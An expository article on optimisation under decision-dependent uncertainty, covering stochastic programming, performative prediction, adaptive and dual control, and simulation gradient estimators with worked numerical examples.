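# Optimisation when decisions change the probabilities: from stochastic programming and control to machine learning

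## What changes when a decision affects the odds

Optimisation under uncertainty is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with making decisions before all the facts are known. A utility buys fuel before winter, and a bank sets its lending rules before it learns who will repay. The usual method assigns a probability to each possible event and picks the decision with the lowest average cost. This assumes that the probabilities stay the same whatever the decision-maker does, which is reasonable for the weather but often wrong for a retailer choosing where to open shops. Pantuso (2025), in *Solution of Stochastic Facility Location Problems with Combinatorially many Decision-Dependent Distributions*, cites an estimate by Shriver and Bollinger that a 10% shorter distance to the store raises customers' spending by 1.9%. A company's choice of sites therefore partly determines the demand it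 will meet there.

Researchers call uncertainty *exogenous* when decisions cannot affect it, and *endogenous* when decisions affect its probabilities or when it resolves. Problems with endogenous uncertainty appear in engineering, operations research, economics and machine learning, often under other names.

### Expected cost and recourse

The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, explains the exogenous case with a gas company deciding how much gas to store for next winter. Gas costs $5 a unit today, and storing a unit for a year costs $1. Next winter will be normal, cold or very cold, each with probability 1/3. Customers will want 100, 150 or 180 units respectively, and the price will be $5, $6 or $7.50. Each combination of weather, demand and price is a *scenario*. If the company has stored too little, it can buy the rest at that winter's price. This corrective purchase is the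 *recourse*, and a problem with a first decision, a random outcome and then a correction is a stochastic program with recourse.

The best plan stores 100 units. Customers will use all of them whatever the weather, so storing each one for $6 now avoids a later purchase that would cost about $6.17 on average. A 101st unit would go unused in a normal winter, so on average it would save less than the $6 it costs. The plan's expected cost, including this year's consumption, is $1,400. A company that planned for the average winter would store 143.33 units and pay $1,479.44 on average.

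The recourse purchase can vary with the winter, but the amount stored must be the same in all three scenarios because the company has to choose it before knowing which one will occur. This requirement is called the *nonanticipativity constraint*.

In symbols, x is the first decision, ω the random outcome, and f(x,ω) the total cost, with the best available correction already counted in. If ω has a fixed distribution P, the problem is

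minimise F(x) = ∫ f(x,ω) P(dω).

The integral is an average over outcomes. With three scenarios it is three costs, each multiplied by its probability, added up. Pantuso and Hewitt (2025), in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, call it a "fundamental assumption" of this problem that P is known and independent of x. Dupačová, in *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty*, sets beside it the version without that assumption:

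minimise F(x) = ∫ f(x,ω) P_x(dω).

The only change to the formula is the subscript in P_x, which means that x now affects the probability of each outcome as well as its cost. P_x is called a *decision-dependent distribution*. Varaiya and Wets (1988) point out in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Approaches and Computation* that if the decision-maker knows P_x for every x, calculating F at any one x is no harder than before. However, the shape of F changes, and efficient methods for minimising F depend on that shape.

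### Reinforcing a bridge, drilling a test well

*Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse* (Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard, 2018) describes a study by Peeta and colleagues of a highway network whose links may fail in a disaster. Spending money to reinforce a link lowers its chance of failing. Suppose a bridge has a 10% chance of failing if it is not reinforced and a 2% chance if it is. A model that kept the probability at 10% in both cases would include the cost of reinforcement but none of its benefit.

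The content of an oil reservoir is fixed, as Hellemo and colleagues note, and drilling a test well only helps the owner find out what it is. Suppose a field has a 40% chance of being good, and a production platform would earn $100 million on a good field and lose $50 million on a poor one. Building without a test earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = $10 million on average. If a test well shows which kind of field it is, the owner builds only on a good one and expects $40 million, less the price of the well, so the well is worth drilling at any price under $30 million. The chance of a good field is 40% whether or not the owner drills. Drilling removes a nonanticipativity constraint, which is the requirement that the owner make the same choice in both scenarios. Most work in stochastic programming on endogenous uncertainty concerns decisions of this kind, which affect information rather than probabilities,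 according to *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019).

The line between the two is less clear than these cases suggest. Some drilling methods can open leaks between layers of rock and make part of the oil unrecoverable, so drilling can change both what the owner knows and how much oil can be recovered. Market research is also hard to classify. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (Abtahi, Rahimian and Khademi, 2026) lets a planner pay for data about customers before opening facilities. In the classical version of its assumption, n units of effort cut the variance of demand from σ² to σ²/n. The research changes only the planner's knowledge of the customers, but the model represents this as a change in P_x. The model also keeps mean demand fixed, whereas a real survey would usually shift the forecast as well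 as narrow it.

Whether a problem is endogenous can depend on how the modeller formulates it. Hellemo and colleagues give the example of a dam. If ω is the flow of the river, the builder cannot influence it, so the dam's strength belongs in the cost function f. If ω is instead whether the dam breaks, the design changes its probability and belongs in P_x.

### Three answers to one problem

A small example is enough to show what goes wrong when a decision-maker overlooks the subscript. A shop chooses how much effort x to put into displaying a product, and ω is the interest customers take in it. The cost is

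f(x,ω) = x²/2 − xω,

where x²/2 is the cost of the effort and xω the revenue, so that a negative cost is a profit. Interest averages 1 + εx. The number ε is the *sensitivity*: how far the distribution of interest moves for each unit of display effort. Since revenue is proportional to ω, only the mean of ω matters for the expected cost:

F(x) = x²/2 − x(1 + εx) = (1/2 − ε)x² − x.

With ε = 1/4 this is x²/4 − x.

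This can be put into scenarios in two ways, and Kočandrle (2024) gives both in general form in *Stochastic programming problems with endogenous randomness*. Interest could be either 0 or 2, with display effort raising the probability of 2 from one half to (1 + x/4)/2. Or the two scenarios could stay equally likely while effort raises both levels of interest by x/4. Both versions give the same mean interest and the same F.

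In the first case, a manager measures interest before there is any display, finds a mean of 1, and treats it as fixed. Minimising x²/2 − x gives **x = 1** and a forecast cost of −0.5. But the display raises mean interest to 1.25, so the actual cost is −0.75. Because the shop has done better than planned, the manager is unlikely to look for the cause of the error.

If the manager does measure again, the new figure is 1.25. For any fixed mean m the best effort is x = m, so effort goes up to 1.25, and interest moves again. The adjusting can stop only where x = 1 + x/4, at **x = 4/3**, with a cost of about −0.89. This is the *stable point*: a decision that is best for the distribution it brings about when that distribution is treated as fixed. Formally, x_S is stable if it minimises ∫ f(x,ω) P_{x_S}(dω) over x, with the subscript held at x_S. (Whether repeated measuring and adjusting, or *retraining*,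 actually arrives there depends on ε and on the shape of f.)

The cost x²/4 − x is lowest at x = 2, where it equals −1. This is the *optimal point*, the decision with the lowest expected cost under the distribution it produces. It is never worse than a stable point, because it minimises F over all decisions, including the stable ones.

A manager who started at x = 2, where mean interest is 1.5, might well not stay there. Taking that mean as fixed, the manager would conclude that reducing effort to 1.5 would bring the cost to −1.125. But interest would also fall, to 1.375, and the cost would rise to about −0.94. At the stable point, x = 4/3, the manager would see no reason to move, because data gathered there make that decision look like the best choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Data about present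 conditions are enough to check whether a decision is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to untried decisions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split the expected cost of a new decision into the cost under present conditions and the amount added by the change in conditions. They call the two mechanisms *learning* and *steering*. Suppose the shop is at x = 1, with mean interest of 1.25, and considers moving to x = 2. Under present conditions, the move would raise the cost from −0.75 to −0.5. But the extra display lifts mean interest to 1.5, which lowers the cost by 0.5 to −1, so x = 2 is the better choice only because of steering.

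In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls the two points "performatively stable" and "performatively optimal". The decision there is a predictive model, and the cost is its error. One of the paper's examples has the same algebra as the display. A forecaster gives an event a probability of 1/2 + θ, and the event's true probability is 1/2 + μ + εθ, so a higher forecast makes the event more likely. (For a second group of cases, all the signs after 1/2 are reversed.) With squared error, ignoring the effect gives θ = μ, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 1/4, the stable forecast is 63.3%, and the event happens 63.3% of the time. The optimal forecast is 70%, and the event happens 65% of the time. The optimal forecast is deliberately too far from 50%, which may not be what anyone wants from a forecaster,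 but its average error is smaller because moving the event's probability away from 50% makes the event easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss from the exaggeration.

### The missing part of the gradient

The gap between the two points comes from a term that the standard calculation leaves out. Many methods of optimisation look for the lowest point of F by following its gradient, the direction and rate of its steepest change. Suppose P_x has a density p(x,ω), so that F(x) = ∫ f(x,ω) p(x,ω) dω. Both factors depend on x, and the product rule gives

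∇F(x) = ∫ ∇ₓf(x,ω) p(x,ω) dω + ∫ f(x,ω) ∇ₓp(x,ω) dω.

The first integral is the average gradient of f, which measures how the value of f at each outcome changes when the distribution is fixed. The second measures the effect of probability moving between outcomes while those values stay the same. Because probabilities always add up to one, any probability gained by some outcomes is lost by others. The second integral is therefore negative when probability moves towards outcomes with lower values of f, and positive when it moves towards outcomes with higher values. It is zero when the distribution is fixed, which is why ordinary methods can omit it.

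In the version of the display example where interest is either 0 or 2, one more unit of effort moves 1/8 of the probability from low interest to high. The cost is 2x lower when interest is high, so the second part is −x/4. The first part is x minus mean interest, or 3x/4 − 1.

| Decision | Mean interest | Expected cost F | Average gradient of f | Part from the movement of P_x | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
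| x = 1 (effect ignored) | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| x = 4/3 (stable) | 1.33 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| x = 2 (optimal) | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

At the stable point the first part is zero, so a method that computes only this part stops there, even though the full gradient is not zero and more effort would still lower the cost. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) makes this criticism of gradient-based retraining. More data of the same kind would not help, because the second part depends on how an unknown distribution changes with x. Gradients of f do not contain that information, as Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, so estimating the second part requires separate methods.

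The profit lost through this omission depends mostly on ε. At ε = 0.05 the stable effort is 1.05 and the optimal effort is 1.11, and the shop gives up about 0.3% of its profit by settling for the stable one, a loss few shops would notice. The stable point falls short of the optimal one here, but it can also overshoot. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the cost is xω and the mean of ω rises with x. The stable point there is twice as far from zero as the optimal one, and its expected cost is exactly that of doing nothing.

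When ε is larger, F can also stop being convex. The display cost f is convex in x, meaning that it curves upwards, and F would be convex too if the distribution were fixed. Any local minimum of a convex function is its lowest point overall, so a search cannot get stuck in the wrong place. Dupačová warns that convexity may be lost once P depends on x. In the example, the curvature of F is 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1/2 and is negative beyond it. Rewriting the problem with a fixed distribution doesn't restore convexity. If we set ω = εx + ζ, where ζ has a fixed distribution, the cost becomes (1/2 − ε)x² − xζ, so the term that causes the problem is now in the cost instead of the distribution.

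Suppose nobody cares about a product until they see it, so that mean interest is εx with no baseline. Let ε = 3/4 and let effort run from 0 to 10. Without a display there is no interest, and the best response to no interest is not to display the product, so x = 0 is stable. It is the only stable point. But F(x) = −x²/4, so x = 0 is also the worst decision available, with a cost of 0 compared with −25 at full effort. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the gap in such cases can be arbitrarily large, even when f itself is strongly convex.

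## Stochastic approximation and adaptive control, 1951–1982

A shop manager who does not know how customers respond to displays can put different amounts of effort into them and observe the results. Statisticians had a method for this kind of search by 1951. Control engineers spent the next three decades on harder versions of the problem, in which each action also changes the starting point for the next one.

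### Searching for a level by trial

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who sets a level x, such as the dose of a drug, and observes a random response y. The response has the distribution H(y|x), which is P_x under another name, and its mean M(x) rises with x. The experimenter knows neither H nor M and wants the level at which the mean response equals a target α. The rule for moving from one trial to the next is

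xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ), with yₙ drawn from H(y|xₙ).

If the response is too high, the next level is lower, and the step sizes aₙ shrink over time.

Suppose an experimenter wants to find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, so that α = 0.5, and let aₙ = 1/n. The first dose is 3. The subject responds (y = 1), so the next dose is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The next subject does not respond (y = 0), so the dose rises by half of 0.5, to 2.75. Another response lowers it by a third of 0.5, to about 2.58. Each subject has a hidden tolerance and responds if the dose exceeds it. As with the dam, whether the uncertainty is endogenous depends on the formulation, because the dose has no effect on tolerances but changes the distribution of responses, which are all the experimenter sees.

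Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance from the right level goes to zero from any starting point. They assumed that responses are bounded, and that M never decreases and is strictly rising at the target. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out, but the steps must shrink slowly enough for the search to cover any distance. Step sizes of 1/n meet both conditions. Robbins and Monro did not claim that the rule is efficient.

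The decision-dependent distribution causes no problem here, because the experimenter needs only unbiased measurements of M at the level in use, and each response is one. Minimising a cost requires more information. If the shop manager used the same kind of rule to bring the average gradient of the display cost f to zero, effort would settle at the stable point rather than the minimum, because the measured gradients omit the effect of P_x changing with effort.

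### A transition law for every action

A *Markov decision process* models a system that changes over time partly in response to decisions. When the system is in state s and the decision-maker takes action u, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′|s,u). A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The transition law p covers every action in every state, including actions that nobody has tried.

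Suppose a shop has busy weeks, which bring in $1,000, and slow weeks, which bring in nothing. A busy week leads to another busy week with probability 0.6. After a slow week, the chance of a busy one is 0.4, or 0.8 if the shop spends $100 on a display. The display adds $400 to expected revenue the next week and $80 the week after, because busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. If the shop never uses another display, the effects over all later weeks add up to $500. Without displays, half of all weeks are busy and the shop earns an average of $500 a week. With a display in every slow week, two thirds are busy and the average is $633 after paying for the displays.

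A manager who knows the transition law can work this out without putting up a display. For larger systems, dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best policy by calculating the value of being in each state. The distribution of states depends on the policy, but the calculation evaluates each policy under the distribution it produces, so the result is the optimal point. The problem is harder when p is unknown.

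### Actions that inform

When the law governing a system is unknown, an action has an immediate effect on the system and also produces data about the law. In *Dual control theory. I*, the Soviet control theorist Feldbaum (1960) introduced the term *dual control* for strategies that take both into account. Feldbaum (1964) wrote in *On a class of dual control learning systems* that such a strategy combines "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state.

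The aims of controlling a system and learning about it can conflict. Suppose an operator wants an output of 1, and the output is bu plus noise of variance 1, where u is the setting of a valve. The operator does not know the valve's strength b, but believes it has mean 0.5 and variance 1. Leaving out the noise, which no setting can remove, the expected squared error is (1 − 0.5u)² + u². It is smallest at u = 0.4, where it equals 0.8. But such a low setting reveals little about b. If beliefs and noise are normally distributed, the variance of b after the observation is 1/(1 + u²), or 0.86 at this setting. Doubling the setting to 0.8 raises the expected squared error to 1.0 and reduces the variance to 0.61. An operator with many periods left will probably find the larger setting worthwhile, but in the last period the extra information has no use.

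Drilling a test well also provides information, but the well has a separate price. Here the operator accepts worse control in order to learn about b, because the same valve setting both controls the system and provides the information. Feldbaum (1961), in *Dual control theory. IV*, derived a general algorithm for the optimal strategy. In principle it is dynamic programming with the operator's beliefs about b added to the state of the system. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the calculation is infeasible for most systems of practical size.

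The conflict disappears when the system is linear with known coefficients, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic, and a single controller retains all past data and actions. The controller can then subtract the effect of its past actions from the data, so those actions don't affect how accurately it can estimate the state. The best action is an *affine* function of the data (a linear function plus a constant). Some engineers conjectured that the best action is affine in all linear, quadratic and Gaussian problems. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that this can fail when two controllers have different information.

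In Witsenhausen's problem, a first controller sees the initial state x₀, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It adds a correction u₁, at a cost of k²u₁². A second controller sees the corrected state only through noise of variance 1, and chooses u₂ to cancel it. The expected total cost is

E[k²u₁² + (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)²].

If the second controller also knew x₀, the first could do nothing and the second could cancel the state exactly, reducing the objective to zero. But the second controller does not know x₀, so how much it can learn depends on the first controller's action.

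With k = 0.1 and σ = 10, the best affine design has a cost of 0.99. Witsenhausen's alternative moves every positive state to +10 and every negative state to −10. The noise is small compared with the gap of 20, so the second controller can identify the value almost without error. The total cost is about 0.40, nearly all of it from moving the states. An affine rule can only stretch or shrink the distribution of states, so it cannot split them into two easily distinguished groups.

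Witsenhausen proved that an optimal design exists for every k > 0 and every σ, but did not find it. Its cost equals the cost of the corrections, plus one, minus the *Fisher information* of the second controller's observation, a measure of how sharply the density of the observation varies. This cost is not convex in the first controller's rule. Computer experiments suggested that it has a large, possibly infinite, number of stationary points, where a gradient search could stop.

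Both controllers' rules in the counterexample can use the exact distributions of the state and the noise, so no law is unknown. The way information is divided between the controllers is enough to make the problem hard, and *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) still attributes the difficulty to it. The form of the cost function also matters. Witsenhausen's has a term in u₁u₂ when multiplied out, and Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, found that affine rules are optimal in a family of similar problems without such a term. Witsenhausen expected the practical consequences to be greatest where control stations are far apart and communicate imperfectly, as in air traffic control.

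### Acting on the latest estimate

Engineers running factories needed a simpler method than dual control. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1974) covers both dual control and *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if the current estimate of an unknown parameter were its true value. A *self-tuning regulator* does this by updating its estimates in each period, usually by least squares, and then applying the control that would be best if they were exact. It does not vary the control to gain information, so any learning is a by-product of ordinary operation.

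Suppose that y is the deviation of some product from its specification, and that

yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + b uₜ + noise.

A regulator minimises the variance of y by cancelling the predictable part with u = −(a/b)y. *Self tuning regulators* (1975) considers the easy case in which b is known to be 1 and the noise in different periods is unrelated. The least-squares estimate of a is then unbiased, and the regulator converges to the minimum-variance one.

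If b is also unknown, the control can be right even when the estimates settle on false values. *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System* (Campi and Kumar, 1996) cites a proof of this for a broad class of linear systems. The simple equation shows why. Once the estimates have settled at â and b̂, they imply that each deviation should be pure noise, because â − b̂(â/b̂) = 0. If the actual deviations had followed a pattern, the data would have contradicted the estimates. So a − b(â/b̂) must also be zero, which means that â/b̂ = a/b. The regulator would therefore apply the correct control even if both estimates were twice their true values.

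This depends on the cost. Suppose the cost is y² + u², which penalises control as well as deviations, and the noise has variance 1. If a = 1 and b = 1, the best rule is u = −0.618y, which leaves a fraction 0.382 of each deviation in the next period. Suppose, however, that the true values are a = 1.618 and b = 2. The same rule still leaves 0.382, because 1.618 − 2 × 0.618 = 0.382, so the data it produces are exactly what the false model predicts. The average cost is 1.618, and the best rule for the true system would reduce it to 1.564. This loss of about 3% could never be detected from more data produced by the same rule.

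### A wrong model that fits its own data

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied the long-run behaviour of certainty-equivalent control in a Markov chain. The transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter θ, whose true value θ₀ is in a known finite set. The designer chooses a policy π_θ for each θ in advance. In the cases of interest, π_θ is the best policy for θ, although the theorem does not require this. In each period the controller finds the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the θ that gives the highest probability to everything observed so far, and takes the action that the policy for that θ prescribes.

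Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimates converge to some θ\* for which

p_θ\*(s′|s, π_θ\*(s)) = p_θ₀(s′|s, π_θ\*(s)) for all s and s′.

The estimated model gives the right transition probabilities for the actions its own policy takes, but it may be wrong about any other action. If it differed from the true model on an action the controller kept taking, evidence against it would accumulate until the controller rejected it. The controller gets no further evidence about actions it has stopped taking.

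In the shop example, the manager is unsure whether displays work and considers two models. In both, a slow week without a display is followed by a busy one with probability 0.4. With a display, the probability is 0.8 in the strong-display model, which is the true one, and 0.45 in the weak-display model.

| Model | Average weekly profit without displays | Average weekly profit with a display in every slow week | Best policy |
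|---|---|---|---|
| Strong display (true) | $500 | $633 | Display |
| Weak display | $500 | $482 | No display |

The manager first puts up a display in a slow week. With probability 0.2, the next week is also slow. The weak-display model gave that outcome a probability of 0.55, so it is now ahead by 0.55/0.2 = 2.75 to 1, and the manager gives up displays. Without displays, the two models make identical predictions, so the ratio stays at 2.75. A success followed by a failure also makes the manager give up displays. The chance of getting stuck within two displays is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, and a shop that gets stuck loses $133 a week.

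Borkar and Varaiya gave a counterexample in which the estimate can settle on a wrong model and the long-run cost is higher than necessary, as Campi and Kumar note. A thesis, *Adaptive Control of Markov Chains*, interprets the points where the estimate can settle as equilibria of a game. As at the stable point in the display example, each policy looks best on the data it generates. The manager in that example ignored the effect of displays, but here the manager's list of models includes the true one. Modelling the dependence correctly is therefore not enough to guarantee the lowest long-run cost.

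An earlier theorem, by Petr Mandl in 1974, gives a condition under which certainty equivalence does identify the true model. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) states the condition as a requirement that any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. Every action then gives the controller evidence that distinguishes the models. The shop's two models make the same predictions for weeks without displays, so they fail the condition. It also fails in any problem where a decision-maker can learn about one option only by giving up another, so the theorem does not cover most of the cases where learning is difficult.

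Herbert Robbins returned to the problem of hitting a target by trial and error in Lai and Robbins (1982), *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*. Iterated least squares applies certainty equivalence to a straight-line model. In each period, the controller fits a line to all past settings and outcomes, then chooses the setting at which the fitted line meets the target.

This rule can also stay at the wrong setting when the range of settings is limited. Suppose the true mean outcome at setting x is x/2 − 1, the target is 0, and settings run from 1 to 3, so the right setting is 2. The first two trials, at settings 1 and 2, come out at 1.5 and 1 because of errors of +2 and +1. The line through these points, 2 − x/2, slopes the wrong way and meets the target at 4, so the controller chooses 3, the nearest setting allowed. The true mean and the fitted line's prediction are both 0.5 there,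 so if later errors stay close to their average of zero, the controller remains at 3 indefinitely and misses the target by 0.5 on average.

The Robbins–Monro rule would lower the setting from 3, because outcomes there are too high on average. It can do this because the experimenter knows in advance that the mean response rises with the setting. Iterated least squares can get stuck at 3 because it has to estimate the slope from data that its own choices have made uninformative. Airlines and online sellers later had the same problem with their sales records.

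### Favouring the hopeful model

One remedy is to experiment on purpose, by adding small random disturbances to the controller's actions or interrupting normal operation from time to time. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, point out that such disturbances must be small or rare enough not to raise the long-run cost. Doshi and Shreve, in *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains*, instead choose at random among the models whose likelihood is close to the highest. In the shop, this would bring back displays whenever the weak-display model's lead was narrow.

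Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a remedy that needs no random experiments. It starts from an observation about the models on which certainty equivalence can settle. Write J(θ,π) for the long-run average profit of policy π if θ is true, and J\*(θ) for the profit of the best policy under θ. At Borkar and Varaiya's limit, the estimated and true models agree about the policy in use, so they agree about its profit:

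J\*(θ\*) = J(θ\*, π_θ\*) = J(θ₀, π_θ\*) ≤ J\*(θ₀).

The first equality holds because π_θ\* is the best policy for θ\*, and the inequality holds because no policy can beat the best one for the true system. So the controller can settle on a model that underestimates the best achievable profit, but never on one that overestimates it. An overestimate leads the controller to try the policy predicted to earn that profit, and the results reveal the error, whereas an underestimate can keep the controller from taking the actions that would reveal it.

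Kumar and Becker therefore tilted the estimate the other way. In the form that Mete and colleagues give, the controller chooses the θ that maximises

J\*(θ)^w(t) × (likelihood of θ).

(Any increasing function of J\* can replace J\*, and in a problem about costs the tilt favours models with low costs.) The weight w(t) must grow without limit, so that a model with a higher J\* can eventually overcome any fixed disadvantage in likelihood. It must also grow more slowly than t, so that it cannot override evidence that keeps accumulating. Together these conditions preserve the agreement between the two models about the policy in use and also ensure that J\*(θ\*) ≥ J\*(θ₀). With the inequality above, this makes J(θ₀, π_θ\*) equal to J\*(θ₀), so the controller ends up with an optimal policy for the true system. It may never learn the true θ, but it doesn't need to in order to maximise long-run profit.

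In the shop, the strong-display model predicts $633 a week and the weak-display model $500, a ratio of 1.267. After one failed display, the weak-display model leads by 2.75 to 1. With w(t) = log t, the tilt overcomes this lead in week 73, and the manager puts up a display in the next slow week. If that display also fails, the lead grows to 7.6 to 1, and the next trial does not come until about week 5,200, a century after the shop opened. With w(t) = √t, the tilt overcomes the two leads in weeks 19 and 74. Both weights satisfy the theorem's conditions, since the theorem concerns only the average over an infinite time.

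A faster-growing weight costs more if the weak-display model is true. Each display then produces evidence against the strong-display model, and the shop runs another only once the tilt has outgrown that evidence. Over 1,000 weeks, a rough calculation gives five or six displays with log t and about 25 with √t. Each display loses $37.50 on average, so even the larger number costs less than $1,000 out of profits of about $500,000, which makes √t clearly the better choice for this shop.

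Kumar and Becker's original proof covered a finite set of candidate models. *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains* (Kumar and Lin, 1982) extended the approach to chains for which the designer knows only which transitions are impossible. A proof for linear systems with infinitely many candidate models came only in the 1990s. Campi and Kumar explain that when the set of models is finite, the lead a wrong model can gain over the true one by chance is bounded, so any weight that grows without limit eventually overcomes it. There may be no such bound when the set is infinite. Their 1998 proof does not need this bound, but it requires that the set of models be bounded, that the weight grow more slowly than log t, and that the controller observe the full state. It holds for all true parameter values except a set of measure zero.

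Later researchers asked how much a controller loses while it learns. The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between the best achievable total profit and the profit actually earned. Mete and colleagues proved that the expected regret of a version of Kumar and Becker's method grows only logarithmically with time, and in their simulations it did better than two established learning algorithms. However, to set the weight so that this guarantee holds, the designer needs lower bounds on the smallest non-zero transition probability and on the difference in profit between the best policy and the next best, and may have neither when the system is unknown. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) addresses the same bias of maximum likelihood in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the transition law.

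## Gradients for simulated systems, 1986–1996

Borkar and Varaiya's controllers had to learn the law of a system while running it. An engineer who simulates a factory or a computer network has already written its law into the program. But each run of the program produces only one random outcome, and most systems have no formula for the expected cost F(x) or its gradient.

*Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation* (Glynn, 1987) begins with a queue in which the decision is the server's speed. *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (Glynn, 1990) has the example of a computer that splits its jobs between two devices of different speeds, where the decision is the share sent to the first. In both cases the decision changes the distribution of the time jobs spend in the system.

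Fu (2005), in *Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, uses a queue whose cost is ω + c/x, where x is the average time the server takes per customer, ω is the time a customer spends in the system, and c/x is the cost of running the server at that speed. If the distribution P_x of ω stayed fixed, the gradient of this cost would be −c/x², which is always negative. A search that used only this term would keep slowing the server down until the queue grew without limit, because it would ignore the benefit of a fast server, which comes entirely from how P_x changes with x.

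The simplest queue does have a formula. If one customer arrives per minute on average, and the gaps between arrivals and the service times are exponentially distributed, the average time in the system is x/(1 − x) minutes, where x is the mean service time in minutes. With c = 1, the best x is half a minute. Researchers tested their methods on this queue before applying them to networks without a formula.

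The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to simulate the system at two nearby settings and divide the difference in cost by the difference in x. The result is mostly noise if the settings are very close, and the wrong slope if they are far apart. A network with 100 adjustable parameters needs at least 101 runs for a single gradient. Searches that use these differences also converge more slowly than the Robbins–Monro rule with unbiased gradients. Fu gives the usual error after n steps as proportional to n^(−1/3) with differences and n^(−1/2) with unbiased gradients. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many steps with differences and 100 times as many with unbiased gradients.

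### Weighting the cost by the score

One way to get an unbiased gradient from a single setting works on the density. The part of the gradient that ordinary methods omit is ∫ f(x,ω) ∇ₓp(x,ω) dω. A simulation cannot estimate this directly, because ∇ₓp is not a density and the program cannot draw outcomes from it. But the derivative of log p is ∇ₓp/p, so ∇ₓp = p ∇ₓlog p. Substituting this turns the integral into an average over outcomes from P_x, and the full gradient becomes

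∇F(x) = E[∇ₓf(x,ω) + f(x,ω) ∇ₓlog p(x,ω)].

The factor ∇ₓlog p is the *score function*. It is positive for outcomes that become more likely as x rises and negative for those that become less likely. Its mean is zero because total probability is always one. The program draws an outcome ω, computes its cost and multiplies the cost by the score. This requires only the cost of that outcome, not a formula for how the cost depends on ω.

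In the display example, let customers' interest be normal with mean 1 + εx and variance 1. The score is then ε(ω − 1 − εx). At x = 2 with ε = 1/4, mean interest is 1.5. If a simulated outcome is 2.5, the cost is −3, the score is 0.25 and the gradient of f is −0.5, so the estimate is −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25. An outcome of 0.5 gives +1.25. In general, if ω = 1.5 + z, where z is the noise, the estimate is

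0.5 − 1.25z − 0.5z².

Its mean is 0, which is correct because x = 2 is the optimal point. Its variance is about 2.06.

Kleijnen and Rubinstein (1996), in *Optimization and sensitivity analysis of computer simulation models by the score function*, trace the score function method to four independent publications of the late 1960s, one of them by Rubinstein. Glynn rediscovered it in 1986, as did Martin Reiman and Alan Weiss, and they called it the *likelihood-ratio method*. Kleijnen and Rubinstein also report a software package that handled hundreds of decision parameters. Estimating the gradients added 10–50% to the simulation's computing time.

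This method's estimates become noisier as simulations get longer. In a queue with exponential service times of mean x, the score for a whole run is the sum of (Sᵢ − x)/x² over all customers, where Sᵢ is the service time of customer i. Each term is independent noise with mean zero, so the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of customers. When x = 0.5, the average time in the system is 1 minute and its true derivative is 4, but the plain score estimate from one run of 10,000 customers has a standard deviation of about 200.

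Glynn's 1987 remedy used the moments when the queue is empty. Service times before such a moment don't affect later customers, so multiplying their scores by later costs only adds noise, and the estimator can leave those products out. For systems that rarely return to a state from which they start afresh, Glynn and Olvera-Cravioto subtract the long-run average cost before multiplying by the score, in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Steady-State Parameters* (2019). This leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged because the score averages zero. They proved that the typical size of the estimate then stays bounded as the run gets longer, while in the plain version it grows with the square root of the run's length. Their analysis assumes that the long-run average is known, but in practice the engineer would have to estimate it too.

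### Holding the noise fixed

Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues developed a different approach, *perturbation analysis*, from the late 1970s. It relies on the way simulation programs produce randomness, which is to transform random numbers whose distribution never changes. Suppose ω = g(x,ζ), where the noise ζ has a fixed distribution Q. Then

F(x) = ∫ f(x, g(x,ζ)) Q(dζ),

and the decision no longer affects the distribution. The chain rule gives the *pathwise derivative*, which for a single decision and a single outcome is

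∇F(x) = E[∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂ω)(∂g/∂x)].

The simplest case is a translation, in which the decision shifts the distribution of outcomes without changing its shape:

P_x(B) = Q(B + Hx).

Here B is any set of outcomes and H is a fixed matrix. By the formula, the outcome is in B exactly when the noise is in B shifted by Hx, so ω = ζ − Hx. The chain rule then adds −Hᵀ∇_ωf to the gradient of f. In the display example, Q is the distribution of interest without a display, and H is −ε. The pathwise estimate is x − 1 − 2εx − z. At x = 2 it equals −z, which has mean 0 and variance 1, about half the variance of the score estimate.

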